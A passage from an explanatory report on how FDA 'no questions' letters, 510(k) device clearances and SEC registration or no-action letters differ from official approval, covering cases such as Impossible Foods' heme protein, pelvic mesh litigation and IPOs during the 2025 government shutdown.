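Part of the agency's explanation is harmless. Its staff had become more willing to call companies with questions and had begun to reject very thin submissions before reviewing them. Many companies that stopped a review later submitted a better notice and received a no-questions letter. Some had only wanted to remove confidential information or redo an estimate of how much people would eat. The FDA can also refuse a request to stop, as it did with one company that had asked it to stop evaluating a notice, filed a second notice,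 and then asked again.

But an outsider could not tell the harmless cases from the others. The FDA's letters generally repeated any reason the company gave, but if the company gave none, the public "had no way to know what the issue was" until the agency answered a new notice, which some companies never sent. The submissions that the FDA turned away at the start are even harder to trace, because the agency leaves its letters about them out of the public inventory.

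In the 2016 rule, the FDA conceded that a cease-to-evaluate letter signals that the notice did not give an adequate basis for the company's conclusion. It promised to describe the reasons in such letters starting October 17, 2016.

The best-known evidence of what lay behind the earlier letters is *Generally Recognized as Secret*, a 2014 report from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group. For the report, Tom Neltner and Maricel Maffini used the Freedom of Information Act to obtain the FDA's correspondence about withdrawn notices. They estimated that about one notice in five ended in a rejection or a withdrawal. That is consistent with the FDA's own figures for 1998 through 2009, when cease-to-evaluate letters made up about 16 percent of its responses and the 16 insufficient-basis letters made up roughly another 5 percent.

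Neltner and Maffini described four ingredients in detail. One was theobromine, a stimulant found naturally in chocolate. The company estimated that people would consume more than five times the amount its own consultant considered safe. Another was sweet lupin, a legume that can cause reactions in people with peanut allergies. The others were the green-tea extract EGCG and the amino acid GABA. Neltner and Maffini found each of the four listed as an ingredient in products on sale.

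This shows that an ingredient can be on the market after reviewers have raised serious questions about it. It doesn't show that the products were dangerous, or even that the company that withdrew a notice was the one supplying them. The FDA itself notes that a company might have cut the amount it used to a level that would not have worried the agency. The report also identified 275 chemicals from 56 companies that appeared to be in use without any notice to the FDA, so reviewers had no chance to ask questions about them.

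### Soy leghemoglobin

Impossible Foods, a California company, makes a meatless burger that looks red when raw and tastes something like beef. Both effects come from soy leghemoglobin, an iron-carrying protein found in soybean roots, which the company produces in genetically engineered yeast. People have long eaten soybeans but not the roots, so there was no real history of eating this protein.

In 2014 a panel of experts hired by the company concluded that the protein was GRAS, and the company sent the FDA a notice. In August 2015 FDA reviewers told the company that its arguments, individually or together, did not establish that the protein was safe to eat. That November the company asked the FDA to stop evaluating the notice. The burger went on sale at a New York restaurant in July 2016.

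This was lawful if the company's own conclusion was right. The company, relying on its panel, continued to describe the protein as generally recognized as safe. Diners had little chance of learning that FDA staff had disagreed. This became widely known in August 2017, when *The New York Times* reported on documents that advocacy groups had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. The company replied that the burger was safe and complied with the rules, which did not require the FDA's agreement.

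Impossible Foods sent a second notice that autumn with more evidence, including a study in which rats ate the protein for 28 days. On July 23, 2018, the FDA answered that it had no questions. In its announcement, the company correctly called the reply a "no-questions letter", but also presented the FDA as having accepted the experts' unanimous conclusion that the protein was safe. "Accepted" is stronger than anything in the standard letter, though most people would probably paraphrase "no questions" that way.

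The company had the same right to sell the burger before and after the letter, but by the time of the letter there was a new animal study and the FDA's reviewers had stopped objecting. For two years the company had called an ingredient "generally recognized as safe" when the reviewers, the last time they were asked, had not recognized it as safe. Nothing suggests that the burger hurt anyone in that time. The FDA's doubts, like Kelsey's first objections to thalidomide, were about missing evidence, and in this case the later evidence supported the company.

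In 2019 the FDA approved the same protein, soy leghemoglobin, as a color additive. The GRAS exemption does not cover color additives, and the protein also colors the raw burger, so the company had to petition the agency before it could sell the raw product in grocery stores. After the approval, "FDA approved" accurately described soy leghemoglobin as a coloring, but as a flavoring it still had only a no-questions letter.

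### Modified crops and cultivated chicken

The FDA has used similar letters for foods outside the GRAS notice system. In a 1992 policy, it invited developers of genetically engineered crops to consult its staff before selling the crops. The developer summarizes its safety data, reviewers ask questions, and the agency closes the consultation with a letter.

The FDA's 1996 letter to Monsanto about an insect-resistant corn is typical of the early ones. Officials wrote that it was their "understanding that Monsanto has concluded" that the corn did not differ materially from corn already on the market. They added that Monsanto remained responsible for the safety of its foods. In that passage the FDA recorded the company's conclusion without stating that it had no questions about it.

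In 2001 the FDA proposed requiring developers to notify it 120 days before selling an engineered crop, but it never finalized the rule. Developers have routinely consulted the agency anyway, so this optional step, like the one for food ingredients, has become a normal part of bringing a product to market.

Cultivated meat, grown from animal cells in tanks, drew much wider attention to this kind of letter. On November 16, 2022, the FDA announced that it had completed its first consultation on such a product, chicken from the California company UPSIDE Foods. Officials had no questions "at this time" about the company's conclusion that the chicken was as safe as comparable foods. They wrote in the announcement that the consultation "is not an approval process". News outlets nonetheless ran headlines saying that the FDA had approved lab-grown meat.

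The headlines were also premature, because UPSIDE could not yet sell the chicken. The Department of Agriculture, which inspects poultry plants, still had to approve the label and agree to inspect production. It did both in June 2023, seven months later.

The reporters' use of "approved" was partly understandable, because the Department of Agriculture acted only after the FDA's consultation was over. UPSIDE had to complete the "voluntary" consultation before it could take the compulsory steps. A reporter writing a short headline could reasonably use "approved", the ordinary word for passing an important government test.

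### The case for voluntary notices

The FDA's defense begins with the fact that companies didn't have to tell it anything. Each notice identifies a substance and describes how the company makes it, how much people are likely to eat and the studies behind the safety claim. By the end of 2015, the FDA had filed 614 notices for human food and 18 for animal food.

The FDA lists caffeine as GRAS in cola-type drinks up to 0.02 percent. Companies began adding it to alcoholic drinks without a "no questions" letter, so the agency had to respond after the drinks were on sale. In 2010 it warned four manufacturers that caffeine in these drinks was an unsafe additive, and they stopped distributing them. Energy drinks posed a similar problem on a larger scale. FDA officials complained that once a new use has spread, it can be hard to tell how much people consume and whether the use is lawful.

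The letter gives companies a reason to file voluntarily. Several commenters told the FDA that a written reply would encourage them to do so, and in its cost estimate for the 2016 rule, the agency assumed that companies would send a notice only when they expected to be no worse off for it. This complicates any attempt to stop people from overvaluing the letter, because companies would have less reason to hand over their data if buyers gave it no weight. Letting companies withdraw quietly may also encourage filing, since a company that risks a public refusal might prefer not to ask.

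Exchanges with reviewers can also improve the evidence. Impossible Foods ran its rat study after the FDA questioned its first notice, although the burger was already on sale by then.

Companies choose which ingredients the FDA sees, which weakens the defense. A company with solid published studies has good reason to submit them, while one with a doubtful ingredient can decide not to notify the agency. The ingredients in the notices are therefore probably better supported than those the FDA never sees. Partially hydrogenated oils, once the main dietary source of artificial trans fat, were used in food for many years largely because the industry itself judged them to be GRAS. The FDA had never listed the most commonly used ones as GRAS. In 2015 it determined that experts no longer agreed that these oils were safe for any use in human food.

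### The rule proposed in August 2026

In March 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, told the FDA to explore a rule that would "eliminate the self-affirmed GRAS pathway", according to an article on Mondaq. Such a rule would have stopped companies from deciding for themselves whether their ingredients are safe. The rule that emerged is considerably milder.

HHS, the health department that includes the FDA, announced the proposal on August 10, 2026, and it appeared in the Federal Register the next day as the FDA's *Substances Generally Recognized as Safe* (2026). Companies would have to notify the FDA whenever they conclude that a use of a substance is GRAS, unless an exemption applies. This would make it much harder to keep those conclusions secret, but companies "would still be able to render their own GRAS conclusions", according to a passage quoted by the National Agricultural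 Law Center.

Under the proposed rule, a company could sell an ingredient before sending the notice and during the review, according to Morrison Foerster's *FDA Publishes Proposed Rule to Mandate GRAS Notification* (2026), a law firm's summary. The FDA would have 45 days to decide whether to file the notice, then 180 days to evaluate it, with up to two extensions of 90 days. Filing would satisfy the company's duty before reviewers had assessed the safety case.

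For ingredients already on the market, companies would have a year to use a shorter form. They would identify the substance, describe its uses and prove that it had been on sale, without initially sending the safety analysis. The FDA would add these uses to a new public list. Listing would not mean that the agency had reviewed or accepted the company's safety conclusion, but a shopper who saw an ingredient on an FDA list under the words "generally recognized as safe" would have little way of knowing that.

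The proposal would also give no-questions letters a legal effect they now lack. A use covered by such a letter would need no new notice, and Morrison Foerster notes that other companies could generally rely on the letter if their substance and conditions of use were the same. One letter could therefore excuse a whole industry from notifying the agency about an ingredient, whereas the permission for food packaging belongs only to the company that filed.

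The FDA's proposal includes no new penalty for failing to notify, although the agency would consider the failure when choosing which ingredients to examine. CSPI (2026) called the proposal an important step, but criticized it for lacking clear enforcement and leaving a gap for thousands of chemicals already in food. The group urged New York's governor to sign a state bill that would make companies disclose the safety evidence for such ingredients.

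The FDA may also lack the power to compel notices. In 2016 it set that question aside as outside the scope of its rule. Food Safety Magazine (2026) lists the agency's legal authority among the unresolved questions about the new proposal, and the law firm AGG's summary *Self-GRAS No More?* (2026) predicts a significant challenge.

At a webinar in October, FDA officials defended the proposal as a way to learn more about what enters the food supply. They stressed that qualifying GRAS uses would stay exempt from premarket approval (Sherman, 2026, *FDA cites GRAS oversight gaps in push for mandatory notifications, requests comments*). The comment period runs until December 9, 2026. The voluntary system stays in place unless the FDA issues a final rule. If it does, companies would have 18 months from the rule's effective date to comply.

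## How "cleared" medical devices came to be called approved

In a letter clearing a medical device, the FDA finds only that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, whereas its letters about food ingredients contain no finding. Medical researchers, Congress's analysts and the Supreme Court have all referred to clearance as "approval."

The FDA uses "approval" for a separate and much more demanding review of the riskiest devices. Clearance began as something closer to the waiting periods for packaging and supplements. It has come to look like a license, but it still has some of the limits of a notice.

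### From a 90-day notice to an FDA order

Before 1976 the FDA had no general power to review medical devices before they went on sale. The Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive that went on sale in 1970, caused serious infections and a few deaths, as the Supreme Court recounted in *Medtronic, Inc. v. Lohr* (1996).

Congress's *Medical Device Amendments of 1976* sorted devices into three classes. Class I devices, such as tongue depressors, had to follow only general rules, such as those on labeling and manufacturing. Class II devices were also supposed to meet performance standards. Makers of class III devices, such as pacemakers, would need "premarket approval", which required giving the FDA reasonable assurance that the device was safe and effective.

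A new device went into class III automatically unless it was substantially equivalent to a type already on the market. An equivalent device came under the same rules as the older one. This let companies compete with products sold before 1976 and spared them a full review for every small improvement.

The notice requirement came from a new paragraph of the food and drug law, section 510(k), which is why the industry calls the route "510(k)". A maker had to report to the government at least 90 days before selling a device, giving the device's class and the steps the maker had taken to meet any standards. Congress did not require the FDA to reply, and under the 1976 wording a device could be equivalent even if no official had found that it was.

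A maker could therefore decide for itself that its device was equivalent, send the notice, wait 90 days and start selling if it heard nothing. The risk was that the FDA might later disagree, in which case the maker would have been selling a class III device without approval. A food company that relies on its own conclusion that an ingredient is safe takes a similar risk, though the device maker at least had to tell the agency.

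Kessler and Phillips (2010), in *Public Health Effectiveness of the FDA 510(k) Clearance Process*, say the notice originally had a very simple purpose, which was to sort new devices into the right class. That plan depended on the FDA writing performance standards for class II and calling in the older class III devices for approval. The agency lacked the staff to do either on the scale Congress had imagined, so the notice became the main check on most new devices. GAO, Congress's audit office, reported that by 1988 companies had marketed roughly 36,000 devices and modifications after FDA review, 94 percent of them through 510(k).

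Congress' *Safe Medical Devices Act of 1990* (1990) changed the definition of substantial equivalence so that a device qualifies only if the health secretary, in practice the FDA, "by order has found" that it meets the test. FDA's *SMDA Changes* (1992), an insert for the agency's booklet on 90-day notices, lists as a new provision that a manufacturer must have the FDA's letter before it begins to sell. Companies must still file the notice, but they can no longer start selling a device because 90 days have passed without an answer.

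After 1990, a company needed a signed FDA decision to sell either a cleared device or an approved one, which made clearance easier to mistake for approval. A hospital's purchasing manager would have had to know what each decision was about to tell them apart.

### What equivalence establishes

To clear a device, the FDA compares it with a "predicate", an older device that is legally on the market. The two must have the same intended use. If they also have the same technology, the FDA can clear the new device. If the technology differs, the maker must supply evidence, sometimes from patients, that the new device is as safe and effective as a legally marketed one. The differences also must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness.

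Clearance judges a device relative to its predicate, so its value depends on the predicate. *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011), a report by the Institute of Medicine, which advised the government on health, found that Congress had not designed the process to evaluate whether new devices were safe and effective. The early predicates were devices from before 1976. The FDA had sorted these into classes by type, but it had not assessed the individual products in classes I and II and had put off assessing most of those in class III.

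The comparisons could also form a chain. Suppose the FDA cleared a device in 1979 because it was equivalent to one from 1975, a second in 1984 because it was equivalent to the first, and a third in 1989 because it was equivalent to the second. Even if reviewers were right each time that the new device was about as safe as the last, they would not have established how safe the 1975 device was, and small differences could have added up. Since 1990 companies have not had to trace the chain back, because any legally marketed device can serve as a predicate unless it came through premarket approval.

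Surgical mesh followed this path. Before 1976, surgeons used metal and plastic screens to reinforce weak tissue or bone, as in hernia repairs. Three expert panels recommended putting mesh in class II with performance standards. Kessler and Phillips counted 547 clearances for mesh over the next 34 years, across nearly every medical specialty, and noted that the FDA had not prioritized standards for it. Mesh for pelvic repair later led to some of the main court cases on what clearance is worth.

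When a device uses different technology, reviewers have to decide whether it is as safe as the older one. About 15 percent of the class II and III submissions that the FDA decided in fiscal years 2005 to 2007 involved new technological characteristics, and the agency found nearly all of them equivalent. The Institute of Medicine therefore concluded that "with limited exceptions" a finding of equivalence does not reflect an evaluation of either device's safety or effectiveness. It also acknowledged that long clinical use gives some confidence in the older class II devices still on sale. Clearance probably gives more assurance when the predicate has a long, well-documented record than when the predicate is a recent device that entered by the same route.

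The two reviews also differ in effort. Premarket approval reviews took an average of 1,200 hours and 510(k) reviews an average of 20, according to figures given to Congress in 1987. Makers seeking clearance usually do not have to provide clinical data on safety and effectiveness, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of Medical Devices* (2012).

From 1976 to 2009, the FDA found devices not equivalent in only 1 to 4 percent of each year's notices. Kessler and Phillips object that this rate leaves out companies that withdrew before a decision, often because they could not do the tests the FDA wanted or got poor results. A count of refusals is misleading here for the same reason as with food notices.

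In 1997 Congress exempted most class I devices and some class II devices from the notice requirement, partly so that reviewers could concentrate on riskier products. It also told the FDA to ask for only the "least burdensome" evidence when a device's technology had changed. In 2019 the FDA added an optional version of the route for some well-understood device types, in which a maker meets the agency's performance criteria instead of testing its device directly against a predicate. Meeting a stated standard is more informative than resembling an earlier device, but a device that does so is still cleared, not approved.

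### The ban on claiming approval

The FDA has long tried to stop companies from presenting clearance as approval. Under section 807.97 of its rules in the Code of Federal Regulations, *Misbranding by reference to premarket notification*, a finding of equivalence is not official approval. A maker that cites its compliance with the notice rules in a way that "creates an impression of official approval" is making a misleading claim. This counts as misbranding, a labeling offense that makes the product illegal to sell.

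The test is the impression a claim creates, so a company could break the rule without using the word "approved", for instance by printing the FDA's logo beside its clearance number.

Under a companion rule, section 807.39 of the Code of Federal Regulations (*Misbranding by reference to establishment registration or to registration number*), neither a device factory's registration nor the number that the FDA assigns to it denotes approval of the factory or its products, and suggesting otherwise is again misbranding. In 2016 the FDA wrote a blunter version into the Code for makers of blood products. *Misbranding by reference to establishment registration* adds that registration does not mean "that the products may be legally marketed".

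Until 1997, even the maker of an approved device could not mention the approval in its labeling or advertising, according to FDA's *Labeling Requirements*. Congress repealed that ban along with the matching one for drugs. Since then, companies have been allowed to market approved devices as "FDA approved," but it is illegal to describe any other device that way.

The FDA enforces these rules mainly through warning letters, which are public notices that a company is breaking the law and should correct the problem. Lawyers at the firm Goodwin searched the agency's database for letters sent from 2017 to late 2022 and found four that cited section 807.97 and thirteen that cited section 807.39.

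Many companies made false claims about cleared devices simply by writing on their websites that a device was "FDA approved" or by listing their clearances under the heading "FDA Approvals". One company claimed clearance for a device that was exempt from the notice requirement, promoted it for a use that needed a separate authorization it did not have, and linked to its FDA registration as if that supported its claims.

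Twelve of the registration letters arose from the COVID-19 pandemic and concerned masks and antibody tests. In nearly all of them, the seller had posted a "certificate of FDA registration" from a private firm. The certificates often carried the FDA's logo and images of the American flag. Some included a disclaimer that the certificate did not denote endorsement or approval. The FDA still found these certificates misleading, because the issuers had worded, designed and placed the disclaimers so that readers could easily overlook them.

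Four warning letters in about six years is a small number for a route that most new devices take. It could mean that companies mostly obey section 807.97 or that the FDA seldom pursues those that don't. The agency can also raise a problem without a warning letter, so it has probably intervened more often than that.

The rules do not cover people who have no device to sell. The Congressional Research Service (2009) told Congress that medical devices "must be approved" by the FDA before companies could legally market them. By 2012 it had corrected this to say that many devices "must be reviewed". In *Lohr*, the Supreme Court wrote that most new devices "were approved for the market" through 510(k), though the same opinion explained at length that the process was not approval.

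Medical journals also mistakenly describe cleared devices as approved. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* does so in its title and refers to 222 AI products that the FDA "approved" through the 510(k) pathway. In *Characterizing industry payments for FDA-approved AI medical devices*, one sentence describes a rise in FDA "clearances" and the next reports that more than 1,200 AI devices had "received FDA approval". The writers presumably know the difference and use "approved" as the ordinary word, but a doctor who reads only the abstract may not know that clearance and approval differ.

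### How companies market AI devices

A company can also describe a device's clearance correctly but mislead buyers about what the FDA reviewed. Clark, Kim and Aphinyanaphongs (2023) looked for this problem in *Marketing and US Food and Drug Administration Clearance of Artificial Intelligence*. They identified 119 devices cleared from November 2021 to March 2022 that had substantial software of the kind found in AI devices, and compared each device's marketing with the public summary of its 510(k) submission.

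A device counted as "discrepant" if the company's website advertised AI, or used related terms such as "machine learning", but the summary did not mention AI and the device was missing from the FDA's public list of AI devices. A device counted as "contentious" if the company only hinted at AI in its marketing, with words like "smart". Of the 119 devices, 15 (12.6 percent) were discrepant, 8 (6.7 percent) were contentious, and 96 were consistent.

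The consistent group includes 52 devices for which neither document mentioned AI, so there was no AI claim to check. Of the remaining 67 devices, 23 had marketing that went beyond the summary or hinted at doing so. That is about a third, which is more worrying than the headline figure.

One product whose advertising did not match its summary was NovaGuide 2, an ultrasound system that measures blood flow in the brain. Its maker advertised "cutting-edge AI and advanced robotics". The summary described a system that helps the user set up and take measurements, and its longer section mentioned an algorithm but did not discuss AI.

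Some of these mismatches may be less serious than they look. The company writes or supplies the summary, so reviewers may have known about the software even if the summary does not mention AI. The line between AI and an ordinary algorithm is also blurry, and marketing departments have an obvious reason to call borderline products AI. Clark and colleagues could not search the summaries by keyword, and they had trouble getting marketing material for some devices. They did not suggest that the products were unsafe. Aphinyanaphongs said in AuntMinnie's *Marketing, regulatory summaries may differ with AI tech* that some AI companies "exaggerate what is approved".

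That remark calls cleared devices "approved", and so does the study. Clark and colleagues also write that clearance "implies endorsement of safety and effectiveness". Buyers probably do infer this, but as a statement of the law it gives the impression that section 807.97 forbids companies to create.

Newer studies have looked at the evidence behind AI clearances instead of the advertising. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers 691 devices on the FDA's list through 2023. Of these, 96.7 percent came through 510(k) and three devices came through premarket approval. Only about half of the public summaries described any part of a study. Six devices had a randomized trial, and fewer than one summary in twenty gave the demographics of the people studied. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical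 Devices* points out that clearance does not require prospective testing on people, so many AI devices reach clinics with little or no clinical evaluation.

*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* gives a later count in its title. Patient outcomes are a demanding measure, since a program that flags possible tumors on a scan can be accurate and useful before anyone has shown that it helps patients live longer. But a patient who hears that the FDA has "approved" such a program would likely assume that someone had checked whether it does.

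### Whether FDA review blocks injury suits

The difference between clearance and approval can affect whether an injured patient can sue a device's maker. The 1976 Act bars states from imposing safety requirements on devices "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. Device makers argued that a jury's verdict is such a requirement, because it punishes a company for a design that federal law allowed. If they were right, federal law would override, or "pre-empt", the patient's suit.

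Lora Lohr depended on a Medtronic pacemaker. It failed in 1990, and she needed emergency surgery. Her doctor blamed the lead, the wire that carries the signal to the heart. Medtronic had notified the FDA about that model in October 1982, and the FDA issued a finding of equivalence on November 30. When Lohr and her husband sued, the company argued that this finding, together with the FDA's continuing power over the design, amounted to a federal requirement that a jury could not second-guess.

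The Supreme Court disagreed. It held that Medtronic "exaggerates the importance" of the process, which, in words it adopted from the court below, is "focused on equivalence, not safety". The FDA had not required the lead to take any particular form. It had let the company sell the lead on the same terms as older products, whose makers could always be sued over bad designs. In letting Lohr sue, the justices also relied on the FDA's letter to Medtronic, which warned that the finding did not mean official approval and that any claim creating that impression would be misbranding.

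The Supreme Court reached a different outcome for an approved device in *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* (2008), which concerned a catheter that had gone through premarket approval. The Court held, by eight votes to one, that federal law barred claims that such a device was unsafe or ineffective, including claims of negligent design and inadequate testing. Unlike a finding of equivalence, premarket approval counts as a federal requirement, because the FDA reviews the safety of the particular device and the maker must then keep to the approved design. Patients may still sue over an approved device if the maker broke the federal rules.

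The best argument for the bar is that FDA reviewers weigh a device's benefits to all its users against its risks, while a jury sees one person the device harmed. A jury could drive a device off the market even though it helps far more people than it hurts. But four justices in *Lohr* found it hard to believe that Congress would have used a law meant to protect patients to take away most of their means of compensation without mentioning it. The argument for the bar depends on the FDA having weighed benefits against risks, so it is much stronger for approved devices than for cleared ones.

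These decisions give the makers of cleared devices a strong reason to argue in court that clearance comes close to approval, even though they must not suggest in their advertising that it is approval.

### Whether a jury may hear about clearance

Even if clearance does not block a suit, it might help a company persuade the jury. A maker accused of selling a badly designed device would want to tell jurors that the FDA reviewed it first. But judges may exclude relevant evidence that is much more likely to confuse or mislead a jury than to inform it, and in the pelvic mesh litigation they often excluded evidence of clearance for that reason.

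In the leading appeal, *Cisson v. C. R. Bard* (2016), the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit upheld the trial judge's decision to keep the 510(k) evidence from the jury. It accepted that clearance is weak evidence of safety, and that long testimony about regulatory compliance could lead jurors "to erroneously conclude that regulatory compliance proved" the product safe.

Barbara Kaiser's case raised the same question under a law more favorable to the company. She developed severe and probably permanent pain after her surgeon implanted Prolift, a pelvic mesh made by Johnson & Johnson's subsidiary Ethicon. Indiana law presumes that a product is not defective if it complied with applicable government standards, though the injured person may rebut it. Ethicon argued that clearance was therefore directly relevant. In the Northern District of Indiana's *Kaiser et al v. Johnson & Johnson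 et al* (2018), Judge Philip Simon refused to admit evidence of the clearance, and the jury awarded Kaiser $35 million without hearing of it.

Ethicon lost again in the Seventh Circuit's *Kaiser v. Johnson & Johnson* (2020). The appeals court held that the 510(k) process did not pre-empt the suit and refused a new trial, which Ethicon had sought partly because of the excluded evidence. According to The Indiana Lawyer's *7th Circuit affirms $35 million verdict for Hoosier woman*, the court called Ethicon's support for the presumption "thin". The two appeals courts reached the same result, but neither ruled that evidence of clearance must always be excluded. That decision depends on the evidence in a particular trial, and another judge could weigh it differently.

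Defense lawyers think judges are relying on an outdated description of 510(k). Bexis (2017), a defense-side blogger, argues that the description in *Lohr*, if it was ever accurate, fits the process of the 1980s. The FDA cleared Lohr's pacemaker lead in 1982, when it was comparing new devices with those sold before 1976. Since 1990 the statute has required evidence of comparable safety when the technology changes, and reviewers can demand clinical data. A jury that hears none of this may also wrongly assume that the company put its product on the market without telling anyone.

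Bexis is right that the law changed, but the change matters most for devices with new technology, a small minority of submissions in the mid-2000s. Two decades after the 1990 amendments, the Institute of Medicine still found that most clearances did not reflect an evaluation of safety. A fairer test might be what reviewers did with the particular device. Jurors could learn something from the review if it demanded a clinical study and examined the results, but if reviewers matched a mesh to an earlier mesh, jurors would mainly learn that the FDA had been involved.

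The case for exclusion also rests on judges' guess that jurors will take "cleared by the FDA" to mean "found safe by the FDA", even after an expert has explained the difference. Jurors do seem likely to confuse the two, since even medical researchers and the Supreme Court have called cleared devices "approved" in documents that discuss the clearance process.

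## Securities filings, no-action letters and the legal ban on claiming approval

Judges kept evidence of clearance out of the pelvic mesh trials because they expected jurors to mistake it for proof of safety. Congress had a similar fear about investors in 1933, so it wrote into the securities laws that registration is not approval and made it illegal to tell a buyer otherwise. A year later it added a second clause covering a regulator's "failure to act".

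### The bans of 1933 and 1934

Until 1933 only the states regulated the sale of securities, and officials in many of them could block an offering they thought was a bad deal. Congress chose instead to require disclosure, which lets a company sell a bad investment as long as it describes the investment honestly. A company that sells shares to the public must file a registration statement describing its business, finances and risks, and it must give buyers the main part, called the prospectus.

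A salesman could obviously use a federal filing to reassure a nervous customer. When President Franklin Roosevelt asked Congress in March 1933 for what became the Securities Act, he wrote that the government "cannot and should not take any action which might be construed as approving" new securities or guaranteeing that they were sound.

Section 23 of the Securities Act of 1933, titled *Unlawful representations* in the U.S. Code, covers three facts that a salesman might cite: that a company has filed a registration statement, that the statement is in effect, and that no stop order is in effect against it. (A stop order suspends a statement that the SEC has found to be false or incomplete.) None of these facts counts as a finding that the statement is accurate or means that the SEC has "in any way passed upon the merits of, or given approval to," the security. It is unlawful to tell a prospective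 buyer otherwise, and a willful violation is a crime.

The FDA's rule on new dietary ingredients and Section 23 both state what an agency's silence means, but only Section 23 restricts what a seller may say about it.

The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 extended the idea from new offerings to trading and to public companies' ongoing reports. Under section 26 (*15 USC 78z*), "no action or failure to act" by the SEC or the Federal Reserve Board means that either has approved a security or a transaction. The clause covers reports that officials have examined as well as those they have only received, so if an SEC accountant reads a company's annual report closely and does nothing, that does not count as a finding about the report.

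Congress later used broader wording for bonds. The Trust Indenture Act's section on *Unlawful representations* in the U.S. Code makes it illegal to "represent or imply in any manner whatsoever" that the SEC's inaction amounts to approval.

SEC rules require the front cover of a prospectus to state that neither the SEC nor any state regulator has "approved or disapproved" the securities or judged whether the prospectus is accurate. The usual wording ends, "Any representation to the contrary is a criminal offense." This disclaimer is much easier to find than the FDA's caution about supplements, although researchers have had to run experiments to learn whether people take in such disclaimers.

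The statement is the same whether SEC staff questioned a prospectus for months or never opened it. It warns buyers not to assume that the SEC endorsed the shares, but buyers cannot tell from it how much review took place.

### Why companies switch off the 20-day clock

A registration statement takes effect on the twentieth day after filing unless the SEC intervenes. In an example from the law firm Davis Polk, a company files before 5:30 p.m. on Day 1 and its statement takes effect at 5:30 p.m. on Day 20. Underwriters, the banks that sell the shares, cannot confirm sales before then.

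Most companies going public keep their registration statement from taking effect automatically by putting a paragraph called a delaying amendment on the front. This postpones the effective date until the SEC declares the statement effective, which gives SEC staff time to read it and send comments. The company revises the statement in response, and once the staff have no more comments, they declare it effective at about the time the company wants to sell.

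Companies have good reasons to give up their right to go ahead. Buyers can sue over a false or incomplete registration statement, so a company would rather hear the staff's objections before the sale. Relying on the 20-day period also makes it hard to set a price, because a company can normally leave the price out of its registration statement only if the SEC declares the statement effective. Otherwise it has to name a price nearly three weeks before selling, and if it amends the statement, the 20 days start again.

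An official notice that a registration statement is effective looks a lot like a license, and a company that receives one after months of answering questions from SEC staff may well feel that it has passed a test. But the staff usually remind companies in comment letters that they are responsible for their own disclosures regardless of any "action or absence of action by the staff".

### The offerings that took effect during the 2025 shutdown

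The federal government shut down on October 1, 2025, and for six weeks the SEC could not declare registration statements effective in the usual way. A company could wait, or it could remove the delaying amendment and let its statement take effect automatically after 20 days. On October 9 the SEC staff made the second option easier by announcing that they would not recommend enforcement against companies that used it and left out the price, as the law firm Olshan explained in *SEC Updates Guidance for Issuers to Launch their IPOs*.

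By late October, eight companies had reached the market this way, according to the trade publication IFR's *US IPO market hacks the government shutdown* (2025). In *Taking the Plunge*, Wang, Pinnamaneni and Bee (2025), lawyers at Cleary Gottlieb, counted 132 registration statements filed by November 6 that were set to take effect automatically. Thirty were for traditional initial public offerings, and 20 were for offerings by SPACs, shell companies that raise money first and look for a business to buy afterward. Many of the rest let existing investors resell their shares.

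Several of the public offerings had closed and begun trading by the time of the count. In the 2018–2019 shutdown, the lawyers found only 23 such filings and knew of none that took effect.

About 73 percent of the 2025 filings were amendments to earlier ones, and Wang and colleagues think many of those companies had already dealt with the staff's first comments, so their review had started but not finished. The other 36 filings were new. Unless those companies had sent the SEC a confidential draft earlier, the 20 days may have passed without anyone at the agency reading their statements. Most of the companies going public were small, and investors tend to know less about small companies.

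The news site TechRound wrote that the procedure "essentially provides automatic approval". Frances Kelsey described the old 60-day rule for new drugs in almost the same words. Section 23 prohibits that description even for a registration statement that SEC staff have reviewed. The description was especially inaccurate when the reviewers had been sent home.

The SEC kept its other powers. Mondaq's *SEC Staff Updates Guidance to Enable IPOs During Government Shutdown* explains that if the agency reopened before a company's 20 days ended, staff could ask the company to restore the delaying amendment and finish the review. Even after a statement took effect, staff could send comments or the agency could seek a stop order. Once the government reopened, staff confirmed that they would not recommend enforcement over the missing prices. *Back in Business* (2025), from the law firm Winston & Strawn,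 cautioned companies that the rules against fraud still applied.

### How a no-action letter works

The October announcement was a public promise about enforcement. A no-action letter makes a similar promise to one firm that has asked for it.

Suppose a software company wants to pay overseas contractors partly in shares, and its lawyers cannot tell whether the plan requires registration. They write to the SEC division responsible for the rule. In the letter, they describe the plan in detail, explain why they think it is lawful, and ask for confirmation that the staff would not recommend enforcement if the company goes ahead.

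The staff take the facts from the request and do not investigate them. They may call with questions, and the company's lawyers may change the plan in response. If the staff are satisfied, they reply in a short letter that, based on the facts presented, they would not recommend enforcement. They often add that they are not expressing a view on the legal question, so a company can get the letter without learning whether its lawyers were right about the law. The SEC publishes the reply with the request.

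The promise in a no-action letter lapses if the facts the company gave were wrong or if it does something different from what it described. The SEC's staff can change their minds, and the commissioners can bring a case anyway. A contractor who thinks the company's plan broke the law can still sue, and the judge does not have to agree with the staff.

### How staff letters came to work as law

Lawyers for other companies read the published no-action letters. If the staff had no objection to one company's share plan, a second company can copy the plan and expect the same treatment. Where court decisions are scarce, a letter on nearly identical facts may be the best guidance available. Companies that follow such letters rarely end up in court, so judges get few chances to decide whether the staff were right.

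A dispute over the restaurant chain Cracker Barrel tested the legal status of these letters. After the company announced a policy against employing gay people, a New York City pension fund that owned shares proposed that the company prohibit such discrimination. In 1992 SEC staff told the company that they would not recommend enforcement if it left the proposal off the ballot, and that they would treat other proposals about employment policy the same way. The fund sued the SEC, arguing that the staff had made a new rule without asking for public comment.

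In *New York City Employees' Ret. Sys. v. Sec. & Exch. Comm'n* (1995), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit ruled for the SEC. It held that a no-action letter does not "impose or fix a legal relationship" for anyone involved, so the staff had not needed to follow the procedure for making rules. The fund also could not have the letter reviewed, because it was free to sue Cracker Barrel instead. The letter was still all the company needed to leave the proposal out.

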